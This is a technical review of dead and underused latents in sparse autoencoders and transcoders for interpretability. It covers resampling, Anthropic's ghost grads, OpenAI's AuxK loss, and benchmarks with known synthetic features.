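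The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, suggests that these latents probably never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one activated, the gradient from the sparsity penalty reduced its weights on the neurons responsible. This would have left weights mainly on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the dictionary subtracts b_pre, those neurons supply a nearly constant input, and weights of the opposite sign to that input act like an extra negative bias.

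A real concept can also be very rare, so a latent that seldom fires may still be useful. Bricken and colleagues separated the groups more reliably by also considering each latent's bias and how well its encoder and decoder directions matched. They kept finding rarer features as they trained larger dictionaries, which suggests that the smaller ones were missing some.

Dead latents are also hard to distinguish from rarely active ones in newer work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that, on artificial data, many apparently dead latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to register in the test's window. The paper interprets this as a sign that the dictionaries had settled into poor local minima.

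### Which missing concepts a reset can reach

Resampling can only help with concepts that appear among the 819,200 inputs and noticeably affect the loss. To see how strongly resampling favours common concepts, suppose 1,000 latents are dead, most inputs have a loss of 1, and inputs containing a certain missing concept have a loss of 5. The expected results of one round are as follows.

| Frequency of the missing concept | Inputs containing it | Latents that start from one of them |
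|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 819 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.025 |

The most common concept gets far more latents than it needs, and the rarest probably gets none. A concept that appears in one input in a million has a 44% chance of being absent from the random set.

Squaring the loss helps rare concepts that cause large errors. If one concept is 100 times rarer than another but its inputs have ten times the loss, the two get about the same number of latents. The rule does little for a concept that accounts for only a small part of the activations, however important it is to the model's answers.

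Resetting several latents near one concept can also produce copies. If three latents in the earlier example all started from the input (3, 4), their combined output would overshoot it and raise its loss from 5 to 5.45. Their weights and gradients would also be identical, so ordinary training could not separate them. Exact copies should be uncommon with so many inputs to draw from, but near copies are more likely.

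A reset latent might also copy a live one, because its new direction is the whole input vector, including the parts that other latents already reconstruct well. If the live latents learn to reconstruct the remaining parts first, c falls below λ/2 and the penalty can kill the reset latent again. Even with resampling, more than half the latents in Anthropic's very large dictionaries could be dead, according to *Circuits Updates* of January 2024.

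### What replaced resampling at Anthropic

That January note introduced a replacement called ghost grads, which adds a term to the loss so that dead latents receive a gradient. The method runs the dictionary a second time with only the dead latents and replaces ReLU with an exponential, whose output and slope are always positive. It scales their combined output to half the size of the current reconstruction error and trains them to match that error.

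In the first tests, dictionaries trained with ghost grads had very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled dictionaries with the same number of live latents. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic judged that this often took less computation than training a larger dictionary in which half the latents died.

In February 2024, Anthropic reported a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the loss worse, and early experiments on larger models showed little benefit from ghost grads. *Circuits Updates* of March 2024 reported that other changes to training had made several of the earlier improvements unnecessary.

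The new setup, described in *Circuits Updates* of April 2024, used neither resampling nor ghost grads. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and adding either method didn't lower the loss further. Anthropic thought the most important change was letting the decoder vectors vary in length and multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

Two other changes address the cause of death more directly. Training began with no sparsity penalty and raised it to full strength over the first 5% of steps, which gives latents time to find a useful direction. Each latent's encoder also started out aligned with its decoder, so a latent activates on inputs that contain its own direction. (OpenAI's dictionaries used the same starting point along with an auxiliary loss.)

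Anthropic had tested this setup on dictionaries with up to several million latents. Most latents still died in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which was much bigger.

*Circuits Updates* of January 2025 describes a further revision, based on JumpReLU. It sets each latent's starting bias so that about 10,000 latents activate on each input at first. In a dictionary with a million latents, each one therefore starts out activating on about 1% of inputs. The sparsity penalty rises gradually throughout training. A small extra loss term gives latents a gradient whenever they are inactive, which Anthropic found extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that SAELens, a software library for training dictionaries, now supports the method.

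### Resampling in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers still use resampling, usually with different settings. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied it to a dictionary of 3,072 latents for a medical model. The procedure checked for dead latents every 500 steps, reset those that had not activated for 1,000 steps, and took their new directions from the highest-loss inputs in the current batch.

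Some versions use the reconstruction error as the new direction instead of the whole input. In the worked example, the latent would then start along (1, 2), the part missing from the reconstruction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) does this with inputs drawn at random, regardless of their loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks the input with the largest error in the batch, and turns resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead.

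*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than standard training. The dictionaries had 131,072 latents and were trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Anthropic may have seen no such gain in 2024 because its new setup left few dead latents to reset.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that resampling takes a lot of computation and doesn't address the underlying cause of dead latents, which they attribute to the sparsity penalty. When many dictionary directions overlap, a tiny change in the input can change which latents ought to be active, and a one-step encoder has trouble learning such abrupt changes. Their alternative reduces the penalty on frequently active latents and adds a second penalty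 that makes the best solution more stable.

Chaudhry and colleagues' method still left about 41% of latents dead on artificial data with heavily overlapping directions. TopK left more than 95% dead at typical sparsity levels, although the team trained it without its usual auxiliary loss.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU dictionary with 16,384 latents on artificial data, and 8,069 of them were dead. A revised version, which checked for dead latents every 2,500 steps during the first 80% of training and resampled them, had only 367. The score for detecting the rarest quarter of features rose from 0.19 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the revised version also used a different learning-rate schedule and target sparsity, so resampling may account for only part of the improvement.

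## OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary and the auxiliary loss

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They chose the starting weights carefully and, instead of resetting dead latents, added an auxiliary loss called AuxK that trains them to reconstruct what the live latents miss. After training on 40 billion tokens, 7% of the latents were dead.

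OpenAI's dictionary still had about 1.1 million dead latents, but nearly 15 million were live. Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was twice the size and had nearly 12 million live latents.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died with neither remedy, but they measured this in a smaller test with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. The 90% and 7% figures are therefore for different dictionaries. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) gives 90% as the rate for 16 million latents without the remedies, but Gao and colleagues report no such run.

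### Why larger dictionaries have more dead latents

TopK fixes the number of active latents per token, so a larger dictionary spreads the same number of activations over more latents. The table assumes 32 active latents per token and batches of 131,072 tokens, the batch size Gao and colleagues used for most experiments.

| Latents | Tokens per activation of the average latent | Activations per batch | Activations in 10 million tokens |
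|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1,024 | 128 | 9,800 |
| 2 million | 62,500 | 2.1 | 160 |
| 16 million | 500,000 | 0.26 | 20 |

The average latent in the largest dictionary goes almost four batches between activations, and the reconstruction loss trains it only when it activates. A latent that activates one-twentieth as often as average has about a 37% chance of not activating for 10 million tokens, long enough to count as dead.

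Longer training makes up for only part of this. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the loss to level off grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. A dictionary with 16 times as many latents therefore needs about 6 times as many tokens, so its average latent activates about 2.6 times less often over the whole run.

Getting into the top 32 also becomes harder as the dictionary grows. If the encoder's outputs before TopK start out normally distributed, a latent's output must be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean to be selected from 32,768 latents, but about 4.6 to be selected from 16 million. A latent whose output peaks at 4 standard deviations above the mean would be live in the smaller dictionary but dead in the larger one.

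Simon and colleagues call such a latent "dead-by-TopK", and one whose reading is always negative "dead-by-ReLU". Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the constant offset in the activations strongly predicted how many latents started out dead in either way.

Ayonrinde describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A rarely active latent gets few updates, so it stays less useful than the others and activates even less.

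### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

If a latent's encoder vector and decoder direction are initialized randomly and independently, the latent activates on inputs unrelated to what it adds to the reconstruction.

Suppose an input has length 1, no other latent has reconstructed any of it, and a latent activates at strength s. Adding s times its decoder direction d, which has length 1, changes the squared error by

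s² − 2s(d·a)

where a is the input. With an unrelated decoder direction, d·a is zero on average, so the error rises by s². At s = 0.12, that is a rise of 0.0144. Gradient descent responds by lowering the latent's reading, which makes it less likely to be selected next time.

Gao and colleagues instead start the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors point the same way. If the two vectors are also equally long, s equals d·a, and the same activation lowers the error by 0.0144. Because the latent lowers the error from its first activation, reducing the loss does not immediately require suppressing it. When many latents are active at once, their directions overlap and the benefit is less exact.

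The two matrices are equal only at the start. Training can then make the encoder differ from the decoder, for example so that a latent doesn't activate on a similar concept that another latent represents.

### How the auxiliary loss works

AuxK first flags every latent that has been silent for about 10 million tokens, or 76 batches. For each input, it then takes the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and combines their decoder directions into a reconstruction of the remaining error:

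e = a − â

ê = W_dec z_dead

L = ‖a − â‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Here â is the live latents' reconstruction, and z_dead contains the readings of the selected dead latents and zeros elsewhere. The dictionary's output is still â, without ê, so a dead latent can learn without disturbing the main reconstruction, whereas Anthropic's resets caused spikes in the loss.

The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation, because the dictionary already has to compute every latent's reading, including those of dead latents, to find its top latents. This step takes the most computation.

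Dead latents get plenty of training this way. If 1.8 million of 2 million latents are dead, AuxK selects each of them about 37 times per batch on average, while a live latent activates about 21 times. (The selections are unlikely to be spread evenly, so some dead latents will get much less.)

### One dead latent in numbers

In the earlier example, the live latents reconstruct the input (3, 4) as (2, 2), leaving an error of (1, 2). As before, b_pre is zero. A dead latent has the decoder direction d = (0, 1) and the encoder vector w = (0, 0.25), so its reading is s = 1. Other latents have higher readings, so TopK leaves this one out and the main loss gives it no gradient.

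Suppose AuxK selects only this latent. Its output is (0, 1), which leaves (1, 1) of the error, and the auxiliary loss is 2 instead of 5. Treating the error as fixed, the gradients are

for w: −2[d·(e − sd)]a = (−6, −8)

for d: −2s(e − sd) = (−2, −2)

Gradient descent moves against these gradients. With a step size of 0.1 and the weight of 1/32, w becomes about (0.019, 0.275), and the reading on the same input rises from 1 to 1.16. The decoder direction turns slightly towards the error, to about (0.006, 1) after training rescales it to length 1.

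If this input kept recurring with the same error, d would turn until it pointed along (1, 2), and the reading would grow to 2.24, the length of the error. But once the reading enters the top k on any input, the latent joins the main reconstruction and no longer counts as dead. From then on, only the main loss can keep it active.

The auxiliary loss's weight of 1/32 probably matters less than it seems. Gao and colleagues train with Adam, which scales each step to the size of recent gradients. If a latent gets gradients only from the auxiliary loss, multiplying them all by 1/32 has little effect on its steps once older gradients have faded from Adam's running averages. This may be why they found that training was not very sensitive to the weight.

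AuxK may not help latents whose readings are always negative. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a version of AuxK that keeps only the positive part of each reading, so these latents would get no direct gradient. Simon and colleagues' AlphaFold3 dictionary was also trained with auxiliary losses, and 72% of its latents were dead.

### Comparison with ghost grads

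AuxK resembles ghost grads, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic had introduced five months earlier. Both methods train dead latents on the remaining error, but they differ in almost every other detail.

| | Ghost grads | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before a latent counts as dead | 2 million tokens | about 10 million tokens |
| Dead latents trained on each input | all | typically the 512 with the highest readings |
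| Activation of a dead latent | exponential of its reading | the reading itself |
| Size of the combined output | rescaled to half the error | not rescaled |
| Size of the extra loss | rescaled to match the main reconstruction loss | multiplied by 1/32 |
| Extra computation | about 100% | about 10% |

Ghost grads can train latents with negative readings because they use an exponential, whose output and slope are still 0.0067 at a reading of −5. Since the latents' combined output is only half as long as the error, the gradient tends to raise their readings.

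Ghost grads train every dead latent on every input, whereas AuxK trains only the dead latents that respond most to a given input. This should make it easier for different latents to specialise in different inputs.

Ghost grads are also easy to implement incorrectly. *A note on ghost grads* reports that several implementations add the decoder bias to the dead latents' output. The live reconstruction already includes that bias, so the dead latents' output should not include it.

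### What the ablations found

Gao and colleagues tested their remedies in an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. They used GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and 32 active per token. With AuxK, the transposed start or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell during training. They attribute most of the reduction to using both remedies together.

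They ran their other ablations with about 131,000 latents:

- The transposed start substantially lowered the reconstruction error, so it does more than keep latents alive.
- Scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions match the inputs in size made no difference with the transposed start, and was slightly harmful without it.
- Removing the encoder's bias did not change the final error, though training was slightly slower.
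- Resetting every decoder direction to length 1 after each step slightly lowered the error. A TopK dictionary doesn't strictly need this, because it has no sparsity penalty to evade by shrinking activations.

They also noticed informally that lower learning rates reduced the number of dead latents.

Dictionaries trained without AuxK can also have few dead latents. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU dictionaries, using four rounds of resampling on GPT-2 small and a gradually rising sparsity penalty on GPT-4. These generally had no more dead latents than the TopK dictionaries. The stronger argument for TopK with AuxK is its lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity.

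### Latents that are alive but underused

AuxK stops applying to a latent as soon as the latent activates, even if it then activates only once in several million tokens. Ayonrinde suspected that many revived latents remained underused, and looked at how often latents activate in the dictionaries OpenAI had released.

The latents' activation frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. But the rarest latents, ranked below about 20,000th, activate less often than the law predicts.

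Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter and activates less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts for its rank. A new loss term, aux_zipf_loss, works like AuxK but trains dying latents instead of dead ones. In tests on GPT-2 small, dictionaries trained with it had fewer dead latents than those trained without it.

The same paper introduces Feature Choice, which reverses the TopK rule. Each latent activates on a fixed number of tokens in every batch, instead of each token activating only its top latents, so no latent can be dead. The paper lists a dead rate of 0% for dictionaries with 16 million and 34 million latents, although the experiments it describes use at most about 25,000.

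### Dead rates in recent dictionaries

Many researchers now use AuxK, and it often works very well. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents for medical search on Gemini embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. Adding AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% with 64 active latents, and from 14.1% to 2.0% with 128. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, no dictionary had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

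Dead latents can persist in very sparse dictionaries even with an auxiliary loss. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used AuxK with the usual 512 latents, but dead latents remained in some of the sparsest dictionaries. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* found that dead latents became more common when only about 15 latents were active per input, despite an auxiliary loss. The increase was largest for Matryoshka dictionaries, which train nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups also work on their own.

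In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues adapted AuxK to cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of one of the network's computing blocks from that block's input. In the cross-layer version, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Their transcoders have 32,768 latents for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model. For each token, the auxiliary loss selects the 360 dead latents with the highest scores across all the layers. A latent's score is its reading multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors, so it reflects how much the latent would add to all the layers it writes to. The auxiliary loss again has a weight of 1/32.

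| Transcoder | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 41.2% | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 3.0% | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 3.2% | 27.1% | 0.617 |

The JumpReLU transcoder used the small extra loss that Anthropic had recommended in January 2025 for reducing dead latents, so this remedy doesn't work equally well in every setup. AuxK may not be the only reason for the low TopK rates. Those transcoders began training with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced the number to 360 over the first quarter of training, which also gives more latents a chance to learn early.

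Some releases do not publish a dead rate, including Gemma Scope 2, Google's open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million latents each. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a transposed initialization and a sparsity penalty that rises over the first 50,000 steps. It also plots how often latents activate and reports that an extra penalty eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens.

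### What a low dead count proves

A low number of dead latents shows that most of the dictionary is in use, but not that each latent stands for a concept or that the important concepts have latents.

Gao and colleagues found live latents that seem to represent nothing. They often saw pairs with almost exactly opposite decoder directions among the ten most active latents in a dictionary, and the less active latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They suspect that this latent only cancels out mistaken activations of the other, which would be a sign that training had failed to find a better solution. They also say that many activations in their dictionaries, especially on GPT-4, do not yet correspond clearly to a single concept.

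AuxK also trains dead latents to reduce any reconstruction error, including error that doesn't reflect a concept. Gao and colleagues think some of GPT-4's activations may be unstructured noise. A revived latent could fit a little of that noise and stay alive without representing a concept the dictionary had missed.

Although 93% of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary were live, the dictionary still lost information that GPT-4 uses. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute as GPT-4. This test doesn't identify which concepts were lost.

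A dictionary with more dead latents can still be the better one. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, JumpReLU had almost 14 times as many dead latents as TopK but a higher replacement score within each layer. This score measures how much of the influence on a prediction passes only through latents and not through the transcoder's errors. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's higher score to its larger number of active latents per token.

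Forcing latents to be active can also make a dictionary worse. When Ayonrinde made every latent in a Feature Choice dictionary activate equally often, the dictionary preserved over 10% less of the language model's performance than when activations followed Zipf's law. Neither version can have dead latents, so counting them would not distinguish the two.

Missing concepts therefore need to be measured separately. McDougall and colleagues note that dictionaries completely miss some features that wider ones capture. They list as an open problem measuring how much is missing and how much it matters in practice.

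## Dictionaries tested on data with known features

With artificial data, researchers can count missing concepts exactly because they generated every feature themselves. They can also check whether a dictionary that reconstructs its input well has found the features used to generate that input.

### One latent for two features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with two features and two latents, in which one latent is dead and the other is active for both features. Feature 1 is the vector (1, 0) and feature 2 is (0, 1). They are equally common but never active together. The dictionary has no biases and allows only one active latent per input.

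Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1), so it activates at 1 for either feature, and its decoder direction is (1/2, 1/2). All of latent 2's weights are zero. The dictionary therefore outputs (1/2, 1/2) whichever feature is active. The error is (1/2, −1/2) for feature 1 and (−1/2, 1/2) for feature 2. Each error has a squared length of 1/2, so the total loss is 1. With one latent per feature, the loss would be zero.

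Yet the gradient vanishes. Feature 1 pulls latent 1's decoder direction towards (1, 0), and feature 2 pulls it equally hard towards (0, 1). If latent 1 activates at z, the squared error for either feature is

(1 − z/2)² + (z/2)² = 1 − z + z²/2

This is lowest at z = 1, the current value, so training does not change the encoder either. Latent 2 gets no gradient because all its weights are zero.

### Partial minima and local minima

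The paper calls this point a partial minimum. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, as long as each feature keeps activating the same latents. A local minimum is stricter, because small changes to both together must also fail to lower the loss.

With plain ReLU, which lets both latents be active, the example fails that test. If latent 2's encoder weights and decoder direction are both set to (0.1, −0.1), it activates at 0.1 on feature 1 and adds (0.01, −0.01) to the output, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9802. Changing only the encoder weights or only the decoder direction would not have lowered the loss, so the starting point is a saddle.

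The limit of one active latent blocks this escape, because latent 1 always has the higher reading. The example is then a flat local minimum. Latent 1 can turn gradually towards feature 1 without changing the total error, because the error on feature 2 grows exactly as fast as the error on feature 1 shrinks.

Local optima are harder to escape when features overlap. If two features' directions are 60 degrees apart, a latent that points halfway between them leaves a squared error of 1/4 on each, or 1/2 in total. Turning the latent to point at feature 1 would raise the error on feature 2 to 3/4. Two separate latents would reconstruct both features perfectly, but no small step leads to that solution.

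### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong latents

Even if training escapes, the dictionary may not end up with one latent per feature. Suppose, again with plain ReLU, that latent 1 keeps its encoder weights of (1, 1) and latent 2 has weights of (1, −1). Feature 1 then activates both latents at 1. Feature 2 activates only latent 1, because ReLU turns latent 2's pre-activation of −1 into zero.

With decoder directions (0, 1) for latent 1 and (1, −1) for latent 2, the output for feature 1 is (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0), and the output for feature 2 is (0, 1). The loss is zero and no latent is dead, but latent 1 still responds to both features.

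Latent 1 looks like a detector for feature 2 based on its decoder direction, but using it as one would produce a false alarm every time feature 1 appeared. This problem can't be detected from the loss, which is already as low as possible. Allowing only one active latent would rule out this solution, because it uses two to represent feature 1.

### What the theorems establish

The paper generalises the example to dictionaries of any size. Its theorems use a simplified loss in which no two features are ever active together. If the set of latents that each feature activates is fixed, this loss is convex in the decoder weights for a fixed encoder, and in the encoder weights for a fixed decoder.

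A dictionary with at least as many latents as there are features can bring the loss close to zero by copying the true feature directions, provided that the features overlap little. But the loss is zero whenever the dictionary reconstructs each feature correctly, whichever latents it uses. Many dictionaries can do this, including some in which no latent matches a feature.

Another theorem is too general. It states that if an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent serves several features, that division has a partial minimum with a positive loss. The proof assumes that the encoder's gradient vanishes whenever the decoder's does, which is true in the two-latent example only because the features count equally. If feature 1 counts twice as much, latent 1 gradually stops responding to feature 2. When features overlap, though, training can still get stuck with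 a shared latent even if one feature counts more.

In feature absorption, a latent for a broad concept stops responding to some cases because a narrower latent responds to them instead. For example, a latent for dogs might respond to every breed except border collies. A further theorem shows that an encoder can produce this pattern, but not that training will lead to it.

The simplified loss is also a poor guide unless features are extremely rare. The paper's bound on the approximation error is already as large as the largest possible reconstruction error when an average of one feature is active per input, and the paper's artificial data has about ten.

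### Anchoring latents to known features

Since a low loss doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is right, the paper proposes feature anchoring. Researchers choose some features whose directions they already know and assign a latent to each. An extra term in the loss then pulls those latents' encoder and decoder weights towards the known directions.

The main test used 1,000 artificial features in 768 dimensions and dictionaries with 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The score covered only features without an anchor.

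| Dictionary | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

The gains are real but small. The paper also reports a jump from 0% to 100% for ReLU dictionaries on data with 800 features. That test must have used a threshold much lower than 0.95, because the average similarity between a feature and its best latent was only 0.436.

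Anchoring 30 image classes raised recovery from 0% to about 24% on real image embeddings from CLIP, a vision model. The "true features" were the average embeddings of image classes. These averages can resemble one another, so a latent anchored to one class might also score well on others. Anchoring requires knowing some features in advance, so it cannot directly find a concept that nobody has thought of.

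### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The gap between reconstruction and recovery was much larger in a more crowded test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Their dictionaries matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

When all features were equally frequent, the TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries also recovered almost none of the features.

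BatchTopK differs from TopK only in limiting active latents across a whole batch, so their number can vary between inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this consistently improves reconstruction on two language models. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's stricter limit leaves fewer alternatives to the true features for training to find.

In a second experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

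The uneven feature frequencies explain much of this. In this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most frequent half account for over 99%. A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency, so a dictionary could miss the rarer half of the features and still lose less than 1% of the variance.

Crowding is the likely reason in the first experiment, where every feature mattered equally and frequency therefore can't explain the result. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, any vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the nearest one. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time on what remains, would leave roughly 8%. A dictionary of random directions could therefore reconstruct these activations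 well without containing any of the true features, if the latents for each activation were chosen carefully.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether random directions also do well on a language model by training dictionaries with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, the second froze the encoder weights at theirs, and the third required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

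The table shows average results over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents. The probing test measures how well the best single latent identifies a concept such as a text's language, where 0.5 is chance level. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Editing |
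|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a fourth test, one language model described what activates each latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder was kept near its random starting values scored 0.88.

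Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they say that the restricted dictionaries "match" the trained ones, because no restricted version came close on every test. Across two language models and several settings, the trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing scores in 21 and better editing scores in 20.

The version with the best overall results was also far from random. Its encoder could learn freely, and a similarity of 0.8 lets each decoder direction turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this model.

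The random encoder is a stricter comparison because training could change when its latents activated but not what they responded to. Its probing score of 0.638 probably reflects the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

Some of the small gaps may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated common tests on an unchanged dictionary with different random seeds. Two single-latent probing scores from one run each had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The trained dictionary led the random decoder by 0.029, although averaging three runs makes that figure steadier. Two other common tests, which Korznikov and colleagues did not use, sometimes gave dictionaries lower scores the longer they trained.

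*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. In many settings, dictionaries trained on a random model had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of dictionaries trained on a real one. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their own results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of dictionaries.

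### A larger artificial benchmark

The features in these experiments were independent of one another, unlike most concepts in language. *SynthSAEBench* adds some of the missing structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. A few features are much more common than the rest, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a narrow feature can be active only if its broader parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog.

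The standard dictionary has 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features cannot have their own latent. The paper defends this choice by arguing that dictionaries for language models also always have fewer latents than there are features. But mixing several features in one latent can lower a narrow dictionary's squared error. Some of the imperfect latents may therefore be part of the solution that minimises the training loss, in which case better optimisation alone would not fix them.

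The benchmark scores each latent as a detector for its closest feature, using F1, which is 1 when a detector has no false alarms and no misses. Matryoshka dictionaries scored highest, at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained directly on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information for much better detectors.

Matching Pursuit dictionaries, by contrast, had the best reconstruction and no dead latents, but their latents matched the features poorly. These dictionaries choose latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. When the features had to share fewer dimensions, the dictionaries explained more of the variance but matched the features less well.

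BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka dictionaries did have latents that appeared dead, though many still activated very occasionally. These latents can't represent very rare features, as they might in a dictionary trained on a language model, because even the rarest features here appear about 500 times in a million samples, far more often than the latents activated. This fits the paper's suggestion that training had settled into poor local minima.

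A modified auxiliary loss for Matryoshka dictionaries also supports this explanation. The usual loss trains every dead latent on the error left by the whole dictionary, while the modified loss trains the dead latents in each nested group on the larger error left at that group's level. This change reduced the number of dead latents and improved the match with the true features, especially when few latents were active.

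### Were the features recoverable?

Features that no method could find should not count against a dictionary. The critical-width rule of Guo and colleagues estimates how many dimensions a trained network would need to represent every feature, which gives a rough idea of how crowded each dataset is.

| Artificial data | Features | Average number active | Dimensions | Estimated critical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
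| *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning* | 1,000 | 10 | 768 | 46 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 101 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 210 |

The rule assumes equally frequent, independent features, so it fits the last dataset least well. The 3,200-feature data is at the estimated limit, and the networks that Guo and colleagues trained needed more room than the formula predicted. A real network with 100 dimensions might have left out some of these features, and its activations would then be less crowded than the artificial ones.

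Reading the features is also hard in so few dimensions. If an encoder takes the dot product with each true direction, interference from the 20 active features adds an error of around 0.5 to each reading. Dozens of absent features would then get readings above 1, a typical strength for an active feature, so even a dictionary with perfect directions would often activate the wrong latents.

Still, TopK found nearly all the directions when the features were equally frequent, so those directions were recoverable. A BatchTopK dictionary could have used the same weights. Its training therefore stopped at a worse solution, unless those weights reconstruct the data less accurately under the batch rule.

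Korznikov and colleagues' run on SynthSAEBench is clearer evidence because it reports both explained variance and similarity to the true features. With a target of 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK 80%. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. Since TopK did better on both measures at the same sparsity, BatchTopK's training had probably missed a better solution.

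### How much depends on training choices

Changing a simple setting, such as the number of active latents, can improve recovery more than a special remedy such as anchoring. In the test with 1,000 features, a TopK dictionary recovered 86.7% of them with 128 active latents, 93.9% with 64 and 100% with 32. With 128 active latents, anchoring 100 features raised recovery by only 1.3 percentage points.

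Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true features best in SynthSAEBench's own experiments, but worst of four types when Korznikov and colleagues trained them on the same benchmark. The two papers measure the match slightly differently, but the reversal suggests that a poor result can depend as much on how a dictionary was trained as on its type.

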